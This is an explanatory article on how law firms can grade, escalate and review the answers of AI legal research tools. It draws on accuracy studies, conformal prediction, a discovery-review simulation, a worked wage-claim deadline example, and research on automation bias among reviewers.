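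Lexis+ AI was more accurate when asked about fewer states at a time. On 24 questions, it was right 66 per cent of the time when the researchers surveyed all the states and 83 per cent when they selected up to three. Half of the individual answers changed between the two modes. A lawyer with two or three candidate states should therefore name them and then open the statute in each.

The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool some of them had helped to build. Its answers matched the answer key 83 per cent of the time. The researchers then checked its 181 apparent false alarms by hand and found that 135 were real laws that the US Labor Department's attorneys had missed. Counting these as correct raised its accuracy to 92 per cent. The commercial tools may also have been right in some of the cases marked wrong. On three questions the researchers checked, 3 of 8 apparent false alarms from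 Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 from Westlaw were correct.

A careful search can still miss authority, as STARA's did. It searched only statutes, so it could not find rules on part-time job searches that Utah, Oregon and Nevada keep in regulations or agency policy. Its keyword filters, used to save computing time, also sometimes excluded laws with unusual wording. When a search finds nothing, the lawyer needs to know which kinds of law it covered before concluding that a state has no rule.

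A survey question needs to specify a date as well as a jurisdiction. STARA reported a Michigan method for calculating benefits that applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The provision is still in the state's code, so a search of the current code will find it. Unless the user specifies a date, the tool cannot determine whether she wants current law or the law of 1999.

### Choosing a response to a gap

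When the check finds a decisive gap, someone has to address it. The table lists the main options, using the non-compete question as an example.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Somebody can easily supply the fact | "When did you sign the agreement?" |
| Answer conditionally | There are few possibilities and the law is clear for each | The clause is probably void if she signed on or after 1 July 2023; if she signed earlier, its terms must be reasonable |
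| Search again | Authority seems to be missing | Search Minnesota statutes, because the first answer cited only cases |
| Withhold the affected claim | The rest of the answer does not depend on it | Keep the advice on trade secrets and leave out the conclusion on the non-compete |
| Escalate | Nobody can fill the gap by asking or searching, or filling it takes legal judgment | Decide which state's law governs a client who lives and works in different states |

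When a fact is missing, it is usually best for the tool to ask for it, provided the tool asks only about facts that could change the answer. A lawyer who gets twelve questions before every answer will start typing "unknown" for all of them. If the client can't be reached, a conditional answer lets the work continue. Conditional answers work well with one unknown date, but three unknown yes-or-no facts can produce eight answers, and few readers will follow them all. The condition has to stay in the same sentence as the conclusion, or someone may copy "the clause is void" into an email without it.

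For deadlines, the lawyer can act on the safest assumption while she finds out more. If nobody has confirmed whether a federal agency is a party, she should plan for the 30-day appeal period, not the 60-day one. She should not use this approach to choose between two versions of a disputed fact in a court paper, because she has to tell the court what the evidence supports.

A second search should differ from the first, because sending the same question to the same tool may repeat the omission. The lawyer could look in regulations instead of statutes, try another database, or search for decisions that went the other way.

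Withholding one claim is often better than withholding the whole answer, but the text has to include a note of what is missing. If a memo leaves out the non-compete question without such a note, the client may assume the clause is not a problem. If the overall conclusion depends on the missing point, the rest of the answer is not useful without it, and the whole answer belongs at the "no use until a gap is filled" level.

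Contradictions often need escalation even when they look like simple factual errors. If the client remembers signing in August 2023 and the employer's copy is dated June, asking her again will not settle which date is right. A lawyer has to look at the evidence for each date and decide whether the client can prove hers.

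## Turning the grades into a supervision level

A client asks, "How long do I have to sue for unpaid wages?", and his lawyer passes the question to an AI tool. The tool answers that federal law allows two years for unpaid overtime, or three if the violation was willful, and cites the right statute. This is a rule lookup, one of the easier question types, and the citation passes all six evidence checks. But nobody has told the tool which state the client works in, and some states allow much more time. The protocol has to turn two good grades and a very bad one into a single supervision level.

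### Three ways to combine the grades

A lookup table assigns a supervision level to every combination of grades. This example table covers rule lookups in which the gap check found nothing missing.

| Evidence grade | Low harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Spot check | Check of every source |
| Limited | Check of every source | Independent research by a lawyer |
| Failed | Check of every source, after someone replaces the citation | Independent research by a lawyer |
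| Unverified | Check of every source | No use until a gap is filled |

A lawyer can read the table in seconds and argue with any entry. The drawback is that somebody at the firm has to decide 192 entries, one for each combination of six question types, four evidence grades, two harm ratings and four possible results of the gap check.

A weighted score turns the grades into numbers and averages them. Suppose the grades run from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), and the rounded average sets the supervision level, from 0 for "no use until a gap is filled" to 3 for a spot check. The wage question gets 3 for its type, 3 for its evidence and 0 for its jurisdiction. The average is 2, so the protocol requires a check of every source. The lawyer opens the federal statute, finds that the tool reported it correctly, and approves an answer that gives a time period that may be years too short.

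Giving jurisdiction more weight does not solve the problem, because no set of weights can make each grade decisive. If jurisdiction has weight *w* and the other two grades share the rest equally, the wage question scores 3(1 − *w*), which rounds to 0 only if *w* is above 5/6. At that weight, an answer with a known jurisdiction and an invented citation would score about 2.75 and get a spot check.

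Multiplying the grades works better. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) does this to score whole organisations. In one example, five capabilities rate 0.9 and human oversight rates 0. Averaging gives 0.675 after a deduction for unresolved risk, while multiplying gives 0. The wage question would also score 0, because the cube root of 3 × 3 × 0 is 0. But if the jurisdiction grade were 1, the result would be about 2.1, so two strong grades could still hide a serious weakness.

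Under a worst-grade rule, the lowest grade sets the supervision level. The wage question gets a 0, so nobody relies on the answer until the client says where he works.

### What the worst-grade rule costs

The worst-grade rule requires people to check more answers in full than averaging the grades would. Suppose each of the three grades drops from 3 to 2 in 20 per cent of answers, independently of the others. At least one grade then drops in 48.8 per cent of answers (1 − 0.8³), and all of those need a check of every source. With averaging, an answer with a single 2 still rounds to 3, so only the 10.4 per cent of answers with two or three weak grades need that check. With six grades, the worst-grade rule would require more than a spot check for 73.8 per cent of answers. The rule's real figures should be lower, because weaknesses often occur together. For example, an obscure agency rule may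 be both hard to find and hard to apply.

*READY or Not* (2026) measured how much human review a similar rule required in medical cases. The software could answer yes, no or "indeterminate", for instance because data were missing. One policy sent every indeterminate answer to a person and applied a confidence threshold to the yes and no answers. The other applied a confidence threshold to all answers. Across 496 settings, the first policy sent an average of 48.9 per cent of cases to review, compared with 53.0 per cent for the second, although it needed more review in 206 of the settings. It could never have needed less review at the same threshold, so it must have saved review by accepting yes and no answers at a lower one.

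*READY or Not* gives the policy as an example of a mistake, because "indeterminate" can be the correct answer and may need no review. The same applies to the wage question. If the tool replies that it needs to know the state, someone has to ask the client, which takes a minute and doesn't require a lawyer.

A firm can therefore use the worst-grade rule for decisive gaps, where averaging does the most damage and the remedy often takes little effort, and a lookup table for everything else. The table stays small because it no longer needs entries for each kind of gap.

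### When review is worth its cost

To fill in the table, a firm has to decide when more checking is worth the money. Review is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the share of errors that the review catches, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error and *c* is the cost of the review.

Suppose, for illustration, that the wage claim is worth $40,000 and the client will lose it if the deadline is wrong. If 5 per cent of such answers are wrong and a source check catches half of the errors, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $40,000 = $1,000. It costs $200 of a lawyer's time, so it is worth doing. A summary of an internal meeting might be wrong 20 per cent of the time, but an error costs only about $50 in confusion. A careful review that catches half of the errors saves an average of $5 and costs $30. The summary therefore deserves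 less checking, even though it is four times as likely to be wrong.

The test can also compare two levels. Suppose independent research catches 90 per cent of errors and costs $900. Compared with the source check, it catches another 40 per cent of errors, worth 0.05 × 0.4 × $40,000 = $800, for an extra $700, so it is just worth doing. If *p* were 4 per cent instead of 5, the extra saving would fall to $640 and the research would no longer be worth the extra cost.

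Firms rarely know *p* or *d*, because of the lack of evidence that Williams points out. The cost of review is easy to estimate, and the loss is sometimes clear, as with a claim for a fixed sum. Not knowing *p* and *d* matters less when the two sides of the comparison are far apart. The $200 source check pays for itself as long as the tool is wrong more than once in 100 answers, so the firm doesn't need a precise error rate to justify the check, though it would need one to choose between the check and independent research.

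For a source check, *d* is also much higher for errors of commission than for errors of omission. A firm that uses one value for both will do too many source checks and too little research.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) gives a version of the test without *d*. The software may decide a case alone if the chance of error is no more than the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. With the figures above, that limit is $200 / $40,000, or 0.5 per cent. Leaving out *d* assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only half of them, review is half as valuable and the limit rises to 1 per cent.

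Some losses should not go into the formula. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for deciding when AI systems should spend money on review, separates harms with a defensible price from those without one. A wrongful deportation, unlike a wasted hour, has no such price, and a firm that invented one might conclude that a quick check was enough. *RADE* instead proposes capping the probability of each severe harm and comparing costs only among systems that stay under the cap. The equivalent in a supervision protocol is a minimum level of supervision that no calculation can reduce.

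They also warn that the operator has an interest in choosing low figures. A law firm might count only what it would pay in a malpractice claim, which could be close to nothing for a client who will never sue. They say *L* should include the damage to everyone the error affects, and the operator should not set it alone. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not tested it.

### Coverage and selective risk

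Two numbers describe how a protocol performs once it is running. Coverage is the share of answers the protocol clears without escalation, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a tool gives 200 answers, the protocol clears 80 of them, and 4 of those 80 are wrong. Coverage is then 40 per cent and selective risk is 5 per cent.

In symbols, let *g* be 1 for a cleared answer and 0 for an escalated one, and let *e* be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Averaging over all answers,

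coverage = E[*g*]

selective risk = E[*g* × *e*] / E[*g*]

The four errors are also 2 per cent of all 200 answers. A firm can lower that figure by clearing fewer answers, so it is a poor substitute for selective risk. Coverage alone is also a poor substitute, because a protocol that clears every answer has perfect coverage however many of them are wrong.

Most systems choose which answers to clear by setting a threshold on the model's confidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces this approach to a rule that Chow devised for character recognition in 1957, and *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) applied it to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Raising the threshold should reduce both coverage and risk. However, *Cherry-pick Override* argues that a threshold cannot detect conflicting evidence if the model's confidence does not reflect it. A tool may report high confidence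 because its answer follows one of two irreconcilable decisions. The protocol therefore needs the separate check for contradictory authority.

### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets a firm pick a confidence threshold from past cases with known answers rather than by guesswork. The software returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the method guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer.

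Suppose a model predicts whether a court will find a violation of someone's rights, and a firm has 99 decided cases for calibration. For each case, the firm calculates a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. The score is 0.1 if the model gave the true outcome 90 per cent and 0.8 if it gave 20 per cent, so the highest scores mark the model's worst predictions.

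For a 90 per cent guarantee, the firm sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its cutoff. The cutoff's position is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration cases and *α* is the tolerated error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.7.

In a new case, the software calculates a score for each possible outcome and keeps a set of those that score 0.7 or less. If the model gives "violation" a probability of 85 per cent, the scores are 0.15 for "violation" and 0.85 for "no violation". Only "violation" stays in the set, so the software can proceed. If the model gives "violation" 60 per cent, the scores are 0.40 and 0.60, both outcomes stay, and the case goes to a person. In *Careful Judge* (2026), the AI also decides when its set contains one answer, and a person reviews the ambiguous cases.

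The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this guarantee holds on average over the calibration cases and the new case together. The rate can be lower for a particular case or kind of case. It can also be lower among the single-answer sets, whose accuracy a lawyer would most like to know. Suppose the software returns both outcomes in 60 of 100 cases. Those 60 sets always contain the right answer. If 10 of the 40 single-answer sets are wrong, the software has met its 90 per cent guarantee, but a quarter of the answers it cleared are wrong.

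The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives the technical condition as exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases would not change their joint probability. If this condition holds, the guarantee holds even for a poor model. Legal work can easily break the condition, for example when a legislature changes the rule, a vendor replaces the model, or a firm that calibrated on New York cases opens an office in California. With fewer than nine calibration cases, a 90 per cent guarantee is possible only if the software returns every answer every time.

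The method suits questions with a short list of possible answers, which most legal research questions don't have. A firm could instead calibrate on a question that does, such as whether a lawyer's full check would change the tool's answer. The firm would first need many answers that a lawyer had fully checked.

### Escalating uncertain documents in discovery

In US litigation, each side must hand over relevant documents to the other in a process called discovery. Either side may withhold privileged documents, such as a client's confidential request for legal advice. Handing one over by mistake can waive the privilege, so lawyers review the documents first, sometimes millions of them.

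Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, simulated this review with 5,000 synthetic documents that two attorneys had labelled. An agent running on GPT-4o classified each document ten times, with a separate rationale each time. Measured uncertainty was zero if all ten labels agreed and rose as they diverged. When it exceeded a set threshold, the software stopped and sent the document to an attorney, so a lower threshold sent more documents to attorneys.

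| Uncertainty threshold | Documents sent to attorneys | Privileged documents wrongly marked as safe to produce |
|---|---|---|
| None, fully autonomous | 0% | 8.3% |
| 0.7 | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 47.9% | 1.7% |
| Attorneys review everything | 100% | 0.4% |

The first reviews are the most valuable. Sending 12.4 per cent of documents to attorneys reduced the error rate by 3.2 percentage points. Raising the share from 23.7 to 47.9 per cent added about twice as much review as that first step but reduced the error rate by only 1.5 points.

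The cost test can help a firm choose a row. Suppose 500 of 5,000 documents are privileged and attorney review costs $3 per document. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 sends another 1,210 documents to attorneys, which costs $3,630 and prevents between seven and eight disclosures. The firm pays about $480 per disclosure prevented, which is cheap if the documents reveal the client's defence but expensive if they are routine emails.

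Sinha and colleagues estimate that the 0.5 threshold saves 76 per cent of attorney hours at a risk "comparable" to full manual review. Their figures do not support that comparison, because 3.2 per cent is eight times 0.4 per cent. The autonomous agent's reported recall of 74 per cent is also puzzling. If that means recall of privileged documents, the agent missed 26 per cent of them, not 8.3 per cent.

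Working alone, the agent made its first error at step 3.2 on average, in runs that averaged 7.8 steps, so later steps often relied on an earlier mistake. Checkpoints caught an error in 71 per cent of the runs that used escalation. Nobody tested the checkpoints and the uncertainty threshold separately, so some of the improvement in the table may have come from the checkpoints.

The study illustrates the trade-off reasonably well, but a firm should not copy its thresholds. The documents were artificial, and the researchers did not measure how often the two attorneys agreed on the labels. Sinha and colleagues recommend starting at 0.4, a value they did not report testing, and recalibrating every month. Repeated sampling also misses consistent errors. If the agent gives the same wrong label ten times, its measured uncertainty is zero and no attorney sees the document.

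### Testing a combined score on 1,000 human rights cases

Some vendors and practitioners propose a more ambitious way to combine evidence, which is to run each fact in a case through several statistical methods to better predict the outcome. Saka, who works at JudicialMind, tested this on 1,000 real cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system had to predict from the facts whether the court had found at least one violation.

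A language model or a simple word-frequency program gave each paragraph of facts a score between 0 and 1, and formulas then combined the scores. One of them, Bayesian odds updating, starts from the usual rate of violations and adjusts it for each fact as though the facts were independent.

The extra formulas did not improve the predictions. Each system's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case with a violation above a randomly chosen case without one. GPT-5.5 scored 0.851 alone and 0.783 with the formulas, while the word-frequency program scored 0.831 with the same formulas. These differences were within the margin of error. But the formulas clearly made the probabilities less reliable. For Claude Opus 4.8, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from about 16 to 46 percentage points.

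In one case, an elderly man had a child with a married woman, and the domestic courts rejected his paternity claim as too late without considering the child's interests. Opus gave the nine paragraphs of facts scores from 0.56 to 0.97, with an average of 0.79. The court finds violations in about 90 per cent of the cases in the data, so the Bayesian formula treated any paragraph that scored below 0.898 as evidence against a violation, including one that scored 0.81. It multiplied the evidence from the paragraphs together and put the chance of a violation at 12 per cent, but the court found one. A firm that combines its own grades into a weighted score could make the same kind of mistake with much simpler arithmetic.

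Another formula, Dempster–Shafer combination, was worse. When it gave only one outcome, that outcome was wrong about three-quarters of the time. The conformal guarantee still held, because the software returned both outcomes in most cases. Saka removed the formula from the later tests.

In one of those later tests, on 200 cases, Saka reports that the remaining formulas made the language models safer. They raised the share of errors sent to a person from about 68 to 87 per cent, and reduced the share of cases the software decided alone from between 51 and 59 per cent to about 21 per cent. Dividing the errors that escaped by the cases the software decided gives a selective risk of 12 to 14 per cent without the formulas and 20 to 22 per cent with them. On those averages, the combined system let fewer errors through because it decided fewer cases, but it was wrong more often in the cases it did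 decide.

Saka then built a tuned version with corrected probabilities and a separate threshold for each outcome, and tested it on the full set of 1,000 cases. This version used the word-frequency program, since the language models had scored only 200 cases. With a target accuracy of 95 per cent, it produced these results:

| Measure | Untuned version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided without a person | 29.1% | 14.0% |
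| Accuracy on those cases | 85.9% | 96.8% |
| Errors sent to a person | 72.1% | 96.3% |
| Wrong decisions that escaped, as a share of all cases | 3.8% | 0.5% |

Of 1,000 cases, the tuned version would decide 140, get four or five of them wrong and leave 860 for lawyers. The study's abstract describes the last row as "0.5% of errors escaping unreviewed", but unreviewed errors made up 0.5 per cent of all cases, and 3.7 per cent of errors escaped review.

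The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "violation" would be right 89.8 per cent of the time. The untuned version did worse than that on the cases it decided. The tuned version did better, but its error rate for the rarer outcome, "no violation", exceeded the limit in 46 per cent of the random splits of the data, although the design allowed this in only 5 per cent. The 1,000 cases include only 102 without a violation, which is too few to set a reliable limit. Law firms will often have the same problem, because the answers they most need to catch are rare.

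### A router that checks authority and jurisdiction

The two studies escalate cases by uncertainty alone. Sarker's framework for businesses adds the authority of the sources, the jurisdiction and the severity of an error. It first estimates a confidence score *C* from the model's calibration, the sources' authority, the quality of the data, the match with the jurisdiction and any human validation. It then calculates risk as

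*R* = *I* × (1 − *C*)

where *I* is the severity of the possible impact, from 0 to 1. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 has a risk of 0.18 if its impact is 0.9, and 0.04 if its impact is 0.2. If the limit for automatic use is 0.10, only the low-impact answer passes.

The confidence score is a weighted sum, so it has the weakness described earlier. In the version Sarker simulated, an answer with the highest possible model confidence and source authority but the wrong jurisdiction still scores 0.91. The router blocks it anyway, because it escalates or abstains whenever the authority is too weak, the jurisdiction does not match, the risk is too high or the authorities conflict, regardless of the confidence score. This is close to using the worst-grade rule for gaps and a finer method for everything else.

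Sarker has tested the router only on simulated data, in 200 runs of 10,000 decisions each, against a router that used only model confidence. Both handled 44.5 per cent of decisions automatically. The error rate among those was 8.8 per cent with the new router and 12.3 per cent with confidence alone. The new router made 2.5 high-impact errors per 1,000 decisions, compared with 11.9 for confidence alone.

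The new router was almost bound to perform best, because the simulation generated errors from the same confidence formula that the router used, which included authority and jurisdiction. The simulation also gave the router exact values for both, whereas a real router would have to infer them from the documents. Sarker calls the contribution "conceptual and formal rather than field-validated". The results show that the rules work as intended in software, but not how much a law firm would gain from them.

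### The wage question from start to finish

Several limitations periods could apply to the claim of the client who asked about unpaid wages. The U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor* confirms the tool's answer on federal law. The New York State Senate's *Costs, remedies* (2025) and *Civil action* (2015) reproduce the two relevant sections of the state's Labor Law. In California, the period depends on the legal basis of the claim.

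| Legal basis | Time to sue |
|---|---|
| Federal minimum wage or overtime | Two years, or three for a willful violation |
| New York Labor Law | Six years |
| California, liability created by statute | Three years |
| California, written contract | Four years |
| California, oral contract | Two years |

Each rule has details that can change the answer. The federal section covers minimum wages and overtime, so it may not help a client whose employer withheld an agreed bonus. If the client joins a collective action late, his federal claim starts when the court receives his written consent, which may be long after the first worker sued. In New York, the limitations period pauses while the state's labor commissioner deals with a complaint.

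Courts can confuse the periods too. In a New York appeal reproduced by FindLaw, the court held that the trial judge had wrongly applied a three-year limit to state overtime claims and dismissed those that accrued before 28 July 2001.

Without a state, the question has a decisive gap, and the answer falls under "no use until a gap is filled". Suppose the client then says that he works in New York. If the tool adds the state's name to its answer but still cites only the federal statute, the jurisdiction is known but the controlling authority is missing. The answer therefore stays at the same level, and the tool or the lawyer has to search again.

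Once the lawyer has the official text of the Labor Law, the statement "New York allows six years" has a strong evidence grade. For a training handout, it needs only a spot check. The client needs to know his filing deadline, so for him the level does not change until he says when the overtime was due. Suppose he says on 30 November 2026 that his employer should have paid it on 15 March 2024. The lawyer now has every decisive fact, but the harm rating is high, so the table requires a check of every source. She reads both statutes and counts the days herself. The client can file the New York claim until 15 March 2030. The ordinary federal period ended in March 2026, but he can file a federal claim for a willful violation until 15 March 2027.

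The same facts lead to a different level in California. FindLaw (2025) gives the three-year period for statutory claims in a copy of the code current to January 2025, and Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) has the same wording. Neither copy shows that the text is still in force in November 2026. If the lawyer has nothing newer, the evidence grade is "unverified", which for a high-harm question again means "no use until a gap is filled". She can fix this in a few minutes by opening the state's official website.

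The current text of the statutes would not settle which limitation period applies. If the overtime claim arises from a statute, the client has until 15 March 2027. Legalfina reproduces the four-year rule for written contracts, which would give him until March 2028. In a case about transport rates, the Supreme Court of California applied the two-year period for oral contracts and explained that a liability created by statute is one "in which no element of agreement enters". If the two-year period applied to the client's claim, he would already be too late.

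Another source, which a search for wage deadlines could easily miss, is California's unfair competition law. It has a four-year period, and the state's Supreme Court held in *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000) that workers can use it to recover unpaid wages. The evidence for any single period is therefore "limited", and the table requires a lawyer to research the question independently. During that research, she should treat 15 March 2027 as the latest safe date for the overtime claim.

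If the client mentions that his employer also promised him a higher hourly rate over the phone, the lawyer has to grade that part separately. It may be a claim on an oral contract, and the two-year period for it ended in March 2026. She now has to look for a way around a deadline rather than find one, such as a later written confirmation of the promise, and she can't take the answer from the overtime research.

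## What the lawyer does at each level

The California wage claim was assigned to the level that requires a lawyer to do independent research. Suppose the AI tool answered "three years" and the lawyer reads that answer first. She will probably look up the three-year rule, find plenty of cases that apply it and stop, without finding the four-year period under unfair competition law. She will have done the review the protocol required and still missed the relevant authority. A protocol therefore has to specify who reviews an answer, what the reviewer reads and in what order, and when the review is finished.

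### Four procedures

Like the levels themselves, these procedures are an illustration.

| Level | Who reviews | What they open | What they research afresh | When they stop | Who releases the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot check | Anyone who knows the material | The answer and the original text behind a few points | Nothing | The tested points hold up | The reviewer |
| Check of every source | A lawyer, who for a court filing must be responsible for it | Every cited authority, quotation and exhibit | Replacements for citations that fail | Every source passes, or the claim comes out | The lawyer who did the check |
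| Independent research | A lawyer who has not read the AI answer | Primary sources first, the AI answer last | The whole question | Different search routes lead to the same authorities | A second lawyer, if there is one |
| No use until a gap is filled | Whoever can supply what is missing | The client's file, the official text or the court record | The missing point | Someone has filled the gap and reclassified the answer | The lawyer responsible for the matter |

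A spot check can easily miss an error. If a summary contains 20 statements and one is wrong, checking four at random finds the error only one time in five. The reviewer should choose the points where a mistake would matter most, such as names, dates and amounts. If one of them is wrong, she should move the answer up a level instead of just correcting that point, because an error in such a small sample suggests there are others.

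For a source check, the lawyer opens the judgment itself, not the tool's summary. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that, when asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, the Westlaw and LexisNexis AI tools may give a reasonable-sounding answer citing a case that does not say what the tool reported. The lawyer also opens any exhibits. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* reports that one lawyer's office received a brief that cited real case law but referred to an attorney's declaration that did not exist.

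Software can sort the citations so that the lawyer spends less time on the easy ones, a use that *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) supports. But software cannot check the citations for her. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of all the planted errors, so it missed about one in six. The defence lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client.

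Any text that changes during the check needs checking again, a step the Louisiana lawyer skipped after Claude corrected his quotations.

At the "no use" level, the lawyer first gets the missing information, then runs the answer through the protocol again from the start, as happened with the wage question once the client named his state.

Anyone working on the matter should be able to raise a level. Only a lawyer who did not write the draft should be able to lower one, and only for a written reason that concerns the answer, such as a new fact or a less risky use. A filing deadline is not enough. The lawyer who approves the lower level also takes on responsibility. In the order fining Lenden Webb, which Bloomberg Law quotes, the judge wrote that supervisors who remain counsel of record fail in their duty if they do not question defective pleadings, even if they neither drafted nor signed them.

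Many lawyers have nobody to ask. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a count of the 129 firms involved in 114 cases of AI misuse by lawyers. Half were solo practices and another 39.5 per cent had 2 to 25 lawyers. A solo lawyer can pay an outside specialist for help with the hardest questions. For the rest, she can do her own research before she asks the tool.

### Why the research comes before the AI answer

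People tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring) and to look for evidence that supports it (confirmation bias). Legal training does not remove either habit. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, lists controlled experiments with hypothetical cases that found both in jurors and professional judges.

Reviewing an AI answer introduces a third habit, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, summarises the research on this bias in people, who make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Here the terms describe the reviewer's mistakes, which follow from the tool's. If an AI answer omits a controlling case, a reviewer who works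 from that answer will probably miss it too.

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on a machine's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. For independent research, that suggests the following order:

1. The lawyer writes down the question, the jurisdiction, the relevant dates and the facts.
2. She researches the law in primary sources and writes a short answer with a list of authorities.
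3. She saves her answer and only then opens the AI answer.
4. She compares the two and looks into every difference, including any authority that only the tool found.
5. She checks every source that the final text will cite.

In the wage case, the lawyer would start by asking which claims can recover unpaid overtime and how long the client has to file each one. She could find *Cortez v. Purolator* that way, but probably not by asking "Is it three years?"

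The second step has no natural end, but the lawyer can reasonably stop when two different routes, such as a treatise and a citator search from the leading case, lead to the same authorities and further searches add nothing. If the budget runs out first, she should record what she didn't search, so that the person releasing the answer can decide whether to accept the risk.

The lawyer who needs the research has often asked the tool herself and already read its answer. She can give a colleague the question without the answer. If she works alone, she can write her own list of possible claims before going back to the tool's citations, though she will find it hard to forget the tool's answer of "three years".

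### Warnings and penalties help only a little

Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes several experiments that suggest telling reviewers to be careful can't replace the extra work. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students warned about summaries checked them more often. The warning about maths had no significant effect, partly because some students already trusted the tool's maths and the experiment gave them little time.

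Researchers at the Wharton School gave people feedback on each item and cash for correct answers. Both measures reduced deference to faulty AI but did not end it. In another experiment, people classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. Most first assessments were accurate, but people usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed.

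People may keep relying on a system even after they notice its faults. Stetson University's *July 2026 Brain lessons AI and lawyers* (2026) quotes a researcher whose participants played a business simulation with a plainly malfunctioning support system. They noticed the malfunction but continued to rely on the system.

None of these participants was a lawyer at work, and lawyers face heavier penalties than students do. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI briefs because sanctions and malpractice claims make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. This explanation is plausible for invented cases, although the hundreds of lawyers in Charlotin's database show that the incentive often fails. It is less plausible for omissions, which courts rarely punish.

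### The Default Assistant study

The most detailed recent test of people reviewing legal material with AI comes from debt collection cases. If a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment without a trial. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews up to 30,000 requests a year for such judgments in debt cases. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, and a typical file has 55 pages.

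In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 cases in which a debt buyer won a default judgment. Law students applied a checklist written with the court's judges and attorneys, and a majority of three students decided each point. In 4 per cent of the cases, a defect such as an expired time limit should have prevented judgment. In 10 per cent the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32 per cent it should have required corrections first. In a subsample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects of the most serious kind.

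The researchers then built the Default Assistant, which runs on GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the software retrieves the relevant pages and the model picks out quotations and tables. After the software confirms that each one appears in the file, the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the quotations and tables. The reviewer can click through to the highlighted passage.

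In a test, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to 10 minutes per case. The test compared students who saw the recommendations with students who did not. The table shows how often each group got a requirement right, and how often the assistant did alone.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
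| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average, a relative gain of 6.0 per cent. Students with the assistant were 25.9 per cent faster, spending about 37 seconds on each requirement instead of 49. The gains were largest where a reviewer had to search many pages for one fact. Errors about the balance, for example, fell by 62 per cent.

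Averaged across the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93 per cent of the time and the students using it about 94 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues found that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. Since the students using it still got about 6 per cent of requirements wrong, they must also have rejected some correct recommendations.

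The samples for serious defects are small. When the case should have failed outright, students rejected it in 8 of 11 reviews without the assistant and 9 of 11 with it. The improvement was clearer for requests that asked for more than the complaint had claimed, where students caught 11 of 18 without the assistant and 17 of 18 with it. Much of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms about sound cases.

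Law students are also imperfect stand-ins for court staff, who often have months of practice and feedback from judges. The students were new to this kind of case, but they had more than twice as long per case and an explicit checklist, which may have made the unaided group better than real reviewers. The software also marked any requirement a student had not reached as satisfied, which could have hurt the slower group. Nobody knows yet whether people would trust the assistant more after months of use, but the researchers are planning a year-long study with the court that should help answer that.

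For a supervision protocol, the study supports source checks more than independent research. Everything the students needed was in the file, and a quotation showed them where to find it. A lawyer looking for a missing precedent has no such file, and highlighting the cases a tool cited won't show her the one it left out.

### Other experiments with law students

No published experiment appears to have measured how often practising lawyers catch errors in AI research. The closest recent one, reported in Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, tested about 100 upper-level law students. Students who used AI to synthesise legal materials did that task 50 to 70 per cent better than those who worked without it, and faster. In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise a memo. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

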